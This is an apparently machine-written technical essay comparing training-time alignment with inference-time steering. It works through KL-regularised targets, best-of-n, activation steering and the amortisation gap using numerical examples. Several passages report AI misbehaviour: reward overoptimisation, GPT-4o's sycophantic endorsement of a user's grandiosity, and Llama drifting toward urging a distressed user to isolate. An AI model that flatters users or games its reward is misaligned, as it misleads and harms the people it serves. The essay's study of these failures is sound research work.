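# Is behaviour steered at inference time as stable as behaviour learned through training?

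## Trained behaviour, steered behaviour and three meanings of stable

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Broadly, a developer who wants different behaviour can either train the model further, which changes the weights, or leave the weights alone and intervene each time the model produces an output, for instance by drawing several answers and keeping only the best. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach training-time alignment and the second inference-time alignment.

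Control as inference, a theory that treats choosing good outputs as a probability problem, shows that training and inference-time steering can aim at exactly the same behaviour. This does not mean that they maintain it equally well. Two systems that give identical answers at release may behave differently when someone asks a strange question, when an engineer with a copy of the weights tries to remove the behaviour, or when a conversation reaches forty messages.

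### A language model as a probability distribution

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program draws one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the token after that. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

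The model predicts one token at a time, and these predictions together define a probability distribution over all complete answers. Researchers also call the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reference model, π₀, is the model before an intervention.

To say how far an intervention has moved the model, researchers use the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one:

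D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), with the sum over all answers y.

The divergence is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the reference model answers a question briefly 20% of the time and at length 80% of the time (counting each as a single output), and an intervention swaps these percentages. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is then 0.83. It would be 1.61 if the intervention made every answer brief, and 13.8 if it made every reply blank, when the reference model gives a blank reply once in a million times. The measure is lopsided because it grows large where the new model puts a lot of probability on outputs that the reference model hardly ever gives, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training.

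### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training, and it has two main forms. In fine-tuning by examples, a developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Lambert notes that this is the same next-token prediction as in the original training, on far less data, and that developers usually train the model to predict only the answers, so that it doesn't learn to write prompts.

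Reinforcement learning needs a score in place of examples, and a reward model, r, supplies it. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a model (usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number) to predict those choices. The standard recipe puts the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

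Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a probability of about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the odds.

The model now writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. In the usual version it maximises

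average of r(x, y) − β · D(π‖π₀).

The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and strong enough optimisation will exploit the places where the two differ. The score then keeps rising while the actual quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. For example, a crude reward for short answers might well be highest for the blank reply above, but with β at 1, a policy that always gave blank replies would lose 13.8 points to the penalty. The policy that does best under this objective has a known formula, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Training and some inference-time methods can share this target distribution.

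### Intervening while the model runs

The simplest inference-time method is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used but vulnerable to overoptimisation, since it relies on a learned score, as training does.

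Token-by-token reward guidance acts earlier, before each token is chosen. The program multiplies the reference model's probability for every candidate token by exp(w·r), where r scores the answer so far with that candidate added and w sets the strength of the guidance. It then rescales the results to sum to one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents this as the general rule, with particular methods differing mainly in where the score comes from.

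Monte Carlo sampling works on a population of partial answers at once. In *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the program extends each partial answer by a block of tokens, weights it by its reward, and occasionally redraws the population in proportion to the weights, so that promising beginnings are copied and poor ones are dropped. It can also propose a new ending for a weak candidate and accept or reject the change using the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which preserves the intended distribution.

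All of these are decoding-time methods: they sample, score, reweight or search over outputs. Activation steering does none of that. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes vectors of numbers, the activations, that represent the context so far. To build a steering vector, a developer runs the model on two sets of prompts, one that brings out the desired behaviour and one that brings out its opposite, averages the activations of each set at some chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. When the model is in use, the program adds the resulting vector v to the activations x at that layer:

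x ← x + αv

The number α controls the strength. That is the whole intervention as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets it out.

Activation steering edits the model's computation and need not optimise anything while the model runs. The program adds a vector to the activations and the later layers process the result, without sampling alternative answers or consulting a reward model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) records that some developers find their vectors by optimisation, but they do so before the model runs. Steering therefore doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between amortised optimisation, which learns a mapping to good answers in advance, and direct optimisation, which works out an answer afresh for each input. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect on the output varies with the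 activations it is added to and the computation that follows.

Surveys often group reward guidance with edits to activations. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, sort methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, which puts prompting in the first group and both reward guidance and activation edits in the second. This helps practitioners who want to know where to insert code, but it is less useful for a question about stability, because the theory that links training to search over outputs does not directly cover adding a vector to a hidden layer.

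Some changes to activations can also be made by changing weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to altering that layer's bias, a set of constants stored with the other weights. A developer can therefore write the edit into the model once and run nothing extra afterwards, which is called embedded steering.

### Three senses of "stable"

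Steering a model as it runs can be as effective as training it. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues got Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to score 87.8% on the programming test HumanEval without changing its weights, and their method outperformed fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such a score doesn't measure how the behaviour holds up outside the test.

**Stability on new inputs** means that the behaviour holds on inputs unlike those its developer used to build it. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is steadiness under repetition and variation within a familiar domain, from generalisation, which is carrying over to settings that were absent when the developer made the change. Generalisation is more demanding, and it is the one at issue here. Training does not guarantee it. Lambert recounts an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models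 to follow directions through city streets in terms of north and east, then tested them with left and right. The starting model got 80.8% of steps correct on the new directions. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by examples both changed the weights, but the first raised this score to 91.8% and the second cut it to 1.3%.

**Resistance to removal** means that the behaviour survives attempts to remove it by someone with weight access, that is, someone who has a copy of the weights and can run or alter the model with any software. The nearest criterion in Ostermann and colleagues is reversibility. They call fine-tuning hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights alone easy to reverse, and they count easy reversal as a merit because an operator may want to switch a behaviour on and off. It is not a merit when the person who can switch the behaviour off is the one the developer hoped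 to restrain. Even if fine-tuning is hard to reverse, a behaviour it produced might be easy to remove, because removing one behaviour is a different task from restoring the old model without side effects.

**Coherence** means that the system acts as a single policy with one set of aims would throughout an answer, a conversation or a task. Trained models can also lose coherence. Lambert describes a case from Lu and colleagues in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted from its usual assistant character while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress. By the sixteenth turn, it was encouraging the user to leave everyone else behind.

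A behaviour can be stable in one of these three senses but not in another. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer briefly. This conflicts somewhat with training on human preferences, which tends to lengthen answers. Lambert attributes this to raters liking fuller answers on average. The developer fine-tunes the model on several thousand short answers to factual questions. The brevity is now in the weights, so someone who downloads them and wants essays has at least some work to do. But if a user asks for a draft lease, which is nothing like the training examples, the model may well go back to writing pages.

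A second developer leaves the weights unchanged, samples sixteen answers to every prompt and keeps the shortest one that passes an accuracy check. Counting words works as well for questions about leases as for questions about capital cities, so the preference for brevity carries over to new requests, provided one of the sixteen answers is short and passes the check. The preference has no resistance to removal, because anyone who has the weights can get the original model back by skipping the selection step.

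Either system can become incoherent while still giving short replies. Suppose the second system is helping a user plan a house move over twenty messages. Its selection step handles one message at a time and doesn't check that the replies fit together. The shortest acceptable reply to message six assumes a hired van, but the shortest one to message nine assumes a removal firm, so the resulting plan is useless.

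### Keeping a behaviour and keeping an aim

A system can also change its behaviour while keeping the same aim. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has a target of 70°F and turns the heater on below that temperature and off otherwise. The heater runs on a cold morning and stops on a warm afternoon, though the target stays the same. Conversely, a heater with a jammed switch behaves the same way all the time but has no target.

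"Aim" here means only the result that a system's outputs tend to bring about even as circumstances change. The word implies nothing about whether a language model wants anything.

The brief model might aim either to write few words or to save the reader's time, and its answers to ordinary questions would look the same in both cases. The difference would show when a user asked for a lease, because a two-line lease is short but wastes the reader's time. A model that aimed to save time would write the whole document. An experimenter who only counted words would record this as a failure on new inputs, even though the model was still saving the reader's time, which was what the developer cared about.

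A persistent aim is less welcome when the aim is wrong. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic; when a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", it endorsed the idea. Lambert attributes this kind of agreement to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. It is plausible that the model had the same aim, something like winning the user's approval, in thousands of ordinary conversations where that aim looked like helpfulness, and that it behaved differently here because the user was different. The transcript alone can't confirm this, because observers have to infer whatever aim a fine-tuned model has from what it does.

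The objective is more explicit in decoding-time methods, which select outputs using a reward function that the developer chose and can replace. A learned reward model is itself a network, though, and may score answers on grounds that nobody intended. A fixed steering vector specifies a shift in the model's activations but not the result that the shift should produce. If a vector that shortens answers to factual questions happens to make drafted leases longer, the program will keep adding it, because nothing in the procedure measures length.

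## Control as inference: how training and decoding can aim at the same behaviour

A developer's choice of reward model r, reference model π₀ and penalty weight β determines a single best distribution over answers, before any training or sampling. Training can adjust a model's weights to approximate this distribution, and a decoding-time method can sample from it, exactly or approximately. Control as inference derives the same distribution by calculating how likely each answer is, given that the answer turned out well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this framework, taken from a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, to fine-tuning language models.

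### From the objective to the target

For one prompt, write J(π) for the quantity that training maximises:

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · D(π‖π₀).

The prompt x stays fixed throughout, so these lines leave it out. Both terms are averages over the answers that π gives, and they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

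J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and substituting it gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So J has exactly one maximum, at π*, and maximising reward under a KL penalty is the same as minimising D(π‖π*). This divergence measures how far the policy still is from π*, whereas D(π‖π₀), in the original objective, measures how far it has moved from the old model.

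Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and lists its conditions. β must be positive, the reward must have an upper limit (otherwise Z may be infinite), and the reference model must assign some probability to every answer the new policy can give. π* never gives an answer that has zero probability under π₀, however high its reward.

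The last line of the derivation also implies that a policy's shortfall from the maximum J equals β times its KL divergence from π*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) records this as a standard fact, and Liu (2026) states the equivalent for multi-step decisions in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. When β is small, a high J is therefore weak evidence that a policy is close to π*. At β = 0.02, for example, a policy whose J is 0.02 below the maximum has a KL divergence of 1 from π*.

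### The optimality variable

To get the same formula from probability theory, attach a yes-or-no variable O to each answer, with O = 1 meaning that the answer counts as optimal. Korbak and colleagues let the probability of a yes be exp(r(y)/β), taking β as 1 for simplicity, and assume that no reward is above zero, so that this probability never exceeds one. Any reward with an upper limit can meet that condition. Subtracting a constant from every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which Z cancels, so the target stays the same. Bayes' rule gives

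p(y | O = 1) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / p(O = 1).

This is π* again, with p(O = 1) in place of Z. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the target distribution is the posterior. The exponential is a convention, and Korbak and colleagues point out that other choices are possible. To ban curse words, for example, a developer could set the probability of a yes to 0 for answers that contain them and to 1 for all others. The target would then keep all the clean answers in their original proportions.

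O also gives a sampling procedure, called rejection sampling. The procedure draws an answer y from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp(r(y)/β). If it rejects the answer, it draws another and repeats the test. The accepted answers follow π* exactly, and the model's weights don't change.

The training objective comes out of the same set-up. The number log p(O = 1) depends only on the prior and the reward. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives for any policy π

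log p(O = 1) ≥ (average of r(y)/β under π) − D(π‖π₀).

The right-hand side is J(π)/β, and the gap between the two sides is D(π‖π*). Variational inference means raising such a lower bound by adjusting a distribution with a limited number of parameters. In fine-tuning, the parameters are the model's weights.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The weights π₀ exp(r/β) are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives target probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

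| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Divergence from π₀ | Divergence from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Target, π* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.07 |

The target has J = 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77 using unrounded values, which matches the log 2.15 from the derivation. Always answering C gets the most reward, but its divergence of 2.30 gives it a lower J than the reference model.

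Rejection sampling samples from the target distribution exactly. The program subtracts 2 from every reward, then keeps A 14% of the time it is drawn, B 37% of the time and C always. Overall it keeps 29% of its draws, so it needs about 3.4 draws per answer. It needs so few only because the rewards are close together. If the highest possible score were ten points above a typical answer's, the program would keep a typical answer about once in 22,000 draws.

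Best-of-2 returns A only when both draws are A, which has probability 0.6² = 0.36. It avoids C only when neither draw is C, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. It therefore returns B with probability 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 and C with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, the probability that best-of-n returns an output y is the nth power of the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, minus the nth power of the probability that one draw scores strictly lower.

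Best-of-2 moves probability toward the target, but no value of n reproduces it exactly. Best-of-3 gets almost the same average reward as π*, but it moves further from the reference model because it puts too much probability on B. Larger values of n overshoot the target, and best-of-100 returns C 99.997% of the time.

Best-of-n also uses only the ranking of the rewards, not the size of the gaps between them, as *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes. If C's reward rose from 2 to 10, best-of-2 would still return C 19% of the time, while the target would give C a probability of 99.9%.

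### Training as variational inference, decoding as sampling

Statisticians have two broad ways to handle a posterior they can't compute directly. Variational inference fits an adjustable distribution to it, while sampling methods draw from it, or from something near it, without representing it. Korbak and colleagues match fine-tuning with a KL penalty to variational inference and decoding-time methods to sampling. Their simplest example of sampling is discarding unacceptable answers and drawing again. The Monte Carlo method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, which keeps a weighted population of partial answers, is a more elaborate sampling method.

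This view explains what the KL penalty does. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation and code generation in which models trained for reward alone lost fluency and variety. They also point to generative distributional control, which gets comparable results even though it minimises a different divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats the recipe as a special case of distribution matching.

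Fine-tuning on examples can also aim at π*. Fan describes a version in which the developer draws answers from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the model to imitate the weighted set. This minimises D(π*‖π), with the arguments in the opposite order from before. Both divergences are zero at π*, so the order makes no difference if the network can represent π* exactly. If it can't, D(π*‖π) mainly penalises a model for leaving out answers that are likely under π*, while D(π‖π*) mainly penalises it for giving answers that are very unlikely under π*. Two training runs with the same target can therefore produce different models if they minimise different divergences.

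Developers can also train a model to copy what a decoding-time method does. *BOND* trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution, using a mixture of the two divergences, so that a single draw approximates the best of n. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, train a model to match the same distribution using the best and worst of n draws.

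Activation steering does not fit this scheme. A steered model can always be described as the target of *some* reward by defining the reward afterwards as β log(π/π₀), but the same is true of any change to any model, so the description explains nothing. The equivalence is informative only when the developer chooses the reward first and then looks for a policy to match it.

### How near best-of-n comes to the target

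Research on best-of-n began with its divergence from the reference model, which many papers gave as log n − (n−1)/n. That is 0.19 for two draws, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound and can be far too high. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. In the three-answer example, the formula gives 0.19 for best-of-2, but the true value is 0.12. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) concludes that best-of-n may get more reward for its divergence than published comparisons suggest. For long texts, the correction is usually tiny, because the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely answer. With sixteen draws and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005.

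A method with a small divergence from π₀ isn't necessarily close to π*. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show that if a method keeps its divergence from π₀ within some limit, and its average reward is within ε of the highest any policy could achieve under that limit, then its divergence from π* is at most ε/β. Here β is the penalty weight whose optimal policy diverges from π₀ by exactly that limit.

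Yang and colleagues use this to prove that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning converge as answers grow longer, assuming that tokens are independent of each other and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find the same limit when each token can depend on a fixed window of earlier ones, which is closer to how language models work, and the reward is a sum over neighbouring contexts.

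Two features of these theorems limit how well they apply to ordinary use. The divergence *per token* goes to zero, but the divergence over a whole answer may not. The number of draws, n, also has to grow exponentially with the answer's length. At a budget of 0.1 per token, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws and one of 200 tokens about 485 million. Developers who draw sixteen answers are far below these numbers, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cautions that with finite n, best-of-n doesn't necessarily approximate the target.

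Yang and colleagues got more encouraging results in simulations with random models and random rewards. With more than a thousand possible outputs and up to a thousand draws, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum never exceeded 0.01. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5.

The match is much closer if the reward is allowed to change. Let Q(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y, so a median answer has Q = 0.5. When no single answer has much probability, Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n gives y with density n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π₀(y). Since Qⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n−1) log Q), this is exactly the target distribution for the reward (n−1) · β · log Q(y). That reward ranks answers in the same order as r but spaces them differently. With sixteen draws and β at 1, it rises by 24 points from the 10th percentile to the median, but by only 1.4 from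 the 90th to the 99th. Best-of-n is therefore equivalent to using a reward that is much lower for poor answers and barely distinguishes good ones from excellent ones.

Gui and colleagues also find the policy that wins most often in direct comparisons with the reference model at a given divergence. It is the target for a reward proportional to Q itself, and best-of-n comes very close to it. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons, while by their formulas the best possible policy at the same divergence wins 67.6%.

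Balasundaram and Rameshwar identify when best-of-n equals π* without a change of reward. They treat an answer as a single continuous draw and prove that the two are equal if and only if the density of the reference model's scores is highest at a maximum score and falls exponentially below it, at a rate determined by n and β. If the scores follow a bell curve instead, π* has the same curve shifted upwards, while best-of-n has a narrower and slightly lopsided distribution. With a finite set of equally likely answers and a suitable reward, the remaining divergence falls with the inverse square of the number of answers. For ten draws and a hundred answers, it is about 0.00002.

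Two variants get closer to π* with the original reward. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the top scorer. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that its output distribution converges to π* as n grows, provided the reward is bounded and selection uses the same β as training. In the three-answer example, soft best-of-100 gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which match the target to two decimal places.

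Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) found that, at equal average reward, it moved at most 0.007 further from the reference model than the target π* did, assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They offer it as a stand-in for π* because sampling from π* one token at a time would require summing over every possible continuation.

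### What the equivalence assumes

A trained model and a decoding-time method have the same target distribution if they use the same reward, β and reference model and receive the same inputs. Their actual output distributions match only if both also carry out the inference exactly. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

Training and decoding can use the same reward model and still optimise different rewards. Best-of-n has no β. The number of draws plays a similar role, but it changes the spacing of the rewards as well as their strength, as the percentile formula shows. The rewards can also diverge later if the developer replaces the scoring function in the decoding program without retraining the model.

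Training and decoding often use different reference models too. Many developers apply best-of-n to a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. If training had reached π* and decoding then sampled from the target for the same reward again, with π* as the reference, the result would be π₀ exp(2r/β), rescaled, as if β had been halved. In the three-answer example, C's probability would rise from 34% to 66%. In Fan's matched experiments on Qwen3 models, update rules that used the same kind of learning signal changed the models in nearly identical ways when the reference model already covered the desirable answers well, but their effects diverged when coverage was poor.

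Identical inputs are the hardest condition to meet outside a proof. The derivation holds for each prompt separately, as though the developer could choose a new distribution for each one. In practice, as Beirami and colleagues note, developers optimise an average over a set of prompts, and one set of weights has to serve them all. A prompt that never appears in training contributes nothing to that average. π* still exists for that prompt, but the objective does not train the model to match it, so the model's answer depends on how its network generalises. A decoding program repeats the calculation for each new prompt, using the reward model's score, which may itself be wrong.

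Neither training nor decoding performs exact inference. A decoder that draws n answers from the reference model and returns one of them can multiply the probability of any answer by at most n. Suppose the reference model gives some answer once in a million times, and its reward is 14 points higher than any other answer's. At β = 1, the target distribution gives that answer a probability of more than one half. Best-of-16 and soft best-of-16 each return it at most 16 times in a million.

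Trained models often stop short of the optimum as well. Fan limits the equivalence to the target for this reason, observing that algorithms such as GRPO optimise surrogates for J. Yang and colleagues cite indirect evidence from several experiments in which best-of-n scored higher on average than models trained with a KL penalty, at the same divergence from the reference model. No policy with the same divergence as π* can earn more average reward, so if the score was the one the models had trained on, they can't have reached π*. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

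*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, with a separate "gold" model standing in for true preferences. Changing the size of the KL penalty made no difference to the gold score that a policy earned at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would have, and the researchers set its coefficient, β, to zero for the rest of their reinforcement learning experiments. With β at zero, the only optimum is to give the top-scoring answer every time. A run that ends before reaching that optimum stops at a point that depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, so it is hard to justify calling a spread-out π* its target.

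This weakens the claim that the penalty determines where training ends up, but it doesn't show that trained models end up far from every such target. The experiment compared gold scores and divergences, and two policies can match on both while giving different answers. The result from Yang and colleagues also applies to any policy, however it was produced. If training produces a policy with nearly the most reward possible at its divergence, that policy is close to π* for *some* β, even if the developer never set one. Whether a particular model meets that condition has to be measured.

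Another condition is that every token comes from the model's own distribution. This holds when a model writes an answer alone, but in a conversation or a task with tools, some of what happens next comes from other people or from chance. Liu explains that conditioning on success then changes the odds of those outside events too, which makes the resulting policy risk-seeking. Suppose one action earns 1 point for certain and another has a 1% chance of earning 10, with both equally likely under the reference model and β at 1. Conditioning on O = 1 gives a policy that gambles 99% of the time, because successes that large are mostly lucky gambles. The policy that maximises J is calculated with the real odds and gambles 29% of the time. A decoding program that simulated whole episodes, including other people's replies, and kept the best would be risk-seeking for the same reason as conditioning.

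### Equal targets, different systems

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways an aligned model can go wrong. The target may not capture what people want, or the system may not approximate the target well. A mistake in the target affects both training and decoding. If the reward model scores flattering answers higher, π* makes them more likely, and a perfect training run and a perfect sampler would flatter users equally often.

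Training and best-of-n can aim at the same π* and still differ in how close they come to it on a given prompt, because their errors depend on different things. For a given prompt, n, β and the spread of the reference model's scores determine the error of best-of-n, and anyone who can draw enough samples can estimate it. A trained model's error depends on the training prompts, the length of training and what the network can represent, and it can be small on one prompt and large on the next.

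## Stored and computed answers: amortised and direct optimisation

A trained model is an amortised optimiser, which means it applies a mapping it learned in advance. A decoding program works out each answer afresh, so it is a direct optimiser. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who brought this distinction into debates about AI safety, argues that the two should behave differently in situations nobody prepared them for.

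### Two ways to optimise one objective

The distinction comes from variational inference. A statistician can fit an approximate posterior separately for every data point, or can train a network that takes in a data point and outputs the fitted distribution. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, apply this choice to control as inference. Fitting each situation separately means solving

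maximise over θ: E_q(τ;θ)[ log p(O = 1 | τ) ] + H[ q(a | s; θ) ]

and training a network means solving

maximise over φ: E_D{ E_qφ(τ)[ log p(O = 1 | τ) ] + H[ qφ(a | s) ] }.

Here τ is a trajectory, a sequence of situations s and actions a. The adjustable distribution over trajectories is q, and E is an average. O is the optimality variable from the derivation of the target distribution, so log p(O = 1 | τ) is the trajectory's total reward divided by β. H is entropy, which is highest when q spreads its probability evenly over the actions. The parameters θ describe the distribution for one situation, for instance the mean and spread of a robot's next movement. The parameters φ are the weights of a network that takes in any situation and outputs a θ for it, and D is the dataset of situations that training averages over.

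The entropy term does the job of the KL penalty. Millidge and colleagues assume a reference policy that gives all K actions the same probability, in which case D(π‖π₀) = log K − H(π), and adding entropy is the same as subtracting the divergence, apart from a constant. With a language model as the reference, and J_x for the value of J on prompt x, the two problems become

direct: for this x, find the distribution π(· | x) that maximises J_x(π)

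amortised: find the weights φ that maximise the average of J_x(π_φ) over the prompts in D.

The direct problem has a separate solution for each prompt, so the answer to a question about leases does not constrain the answer to one about capital cities. In the amortised problem, all the prompts share φ. The amortised system also stops using the reward once training ends, because it then runs the network without scoring anything.

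*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) defines the amortised approach for any family of related problems, including those outside reinforcement learning. The definition includes a probability distribution over the problems, because a learned mapping can only be judged on the problems it is likely to be given. The approach is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over the problems solved later. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

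Amos also separates two ways of training the mapping. One penalises the distance between the network's outputs and known solutions, which is close to fine-tuning on examples. The other uses only the objective and rewards the network for scoring well on it, as reinforcement learning does. Both produce a network that computes answers without evaluating the objective, which Amos calls fully amortised. A semi-amortised model does evaluate the objective when computing an answer, usually to improve an initial guess over several steps.

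### The amortisation gap

One mapping has to serve every input, and it usually serves each of them a little worse than a separate solution would. This loss is the amortisation gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, defined and measured it for variational autoencoders, which generate images from short numerical codes. A second network, the encoder, takes in an image and outputs a distribution q over the codes that could have produced it. The quality of q is a number L[q], which can never exceed log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the generator gives to image x. If q* is the best distribution of the same form for that particular image, then the total shortfall splits in two:

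log p(x) − L[q] = ( log p(x) − L[q*] ) + ( L[q*] − L[q] ).

The first bracket is the approximation gap, the loss from restricting q to a simple form such as a bell curve. The second is the amortisation gap.

To measure the amortisation gap, Cremer and his co-authors trained autoencoders on three sets of images. They then ignored the encoder's output and optimised q from scratch for each of 1,000 images, or 100 for the hardest set. When q had a simple bell-curve form, the gap made up 1.34 of a total shortfall of 2.77 on handwritten digits, 4.22 of 7.28 on pictures of clothing, and 37.47 of 52.22 on simplified photographs. Its share rose from just under half to almost three quarters as the images became harder. A larger encoder reduced the gap to 1.11 on digits and 3.09 on clothing. All of these images came from the training set, so unfamiliar inputs did not cause the gap.

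The same idea carries over to a language model. If its next-token probabilities can take any values, then the model can in principle express any distribution over answers, which leaves no approximation gap. Its whole shortfall on a prompt is then amortisation gap, and by the identity from the derivation of the target it equals

β · D( π_φ(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x) ).

In the example with three answers, a prompt on which training had no effect would have a gap of 0.27, the reference model's divergence from the target. Best-of-2 also leaves a gap, of 0.06, but this gap would be the same for a prompt unlike anything in any model's training data, provided the reward model scored the answers correctly.

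The gap may hardly matter on familiar inputs. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) estimated it for simulated robots that learn to walk and run. They took 100 random states and used gradient ascent to improve the network's choice of action in each. The improvements were small compared with the objective's value and made almost no difference to how well the trained robots performed. Better optimisation helped mainly during training, when it led the robots to try more valuable actions.

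Inputs from outside the training set are a harder test, and a more flexible network doesn't always handle them better. An encoder that matches its training images very closely can do worse on new ones. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the input images, which forced the encoder to treat similar images alike. The total shortfall on new images fell from 8.54 to 6.34 for handwritten digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for silhouettes of objects, but rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, for characters from many alphabets.

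### A reward that changes after training

Suppose training in the three-answer example has reached the target exactly. The developer then learns that C recommends a drug doctors no longer prescribe, and lowers C's reward from 2 to −2. The new weights π₀ exp(r/β) are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.014, and dividing them by their sum, 1.43, gives the new target.

| Policy | A | B | C | J under the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
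| Trained model, unchanged | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.60 |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best-of-2 with the new reward | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Recomputed target | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

A decoding program that uses the new reward almost stops recommending the drug, starting with the next request. The trained model keeps recommending it a third of the time until someone retrains it. By the new standard, the trained model is worse than it was before any training.

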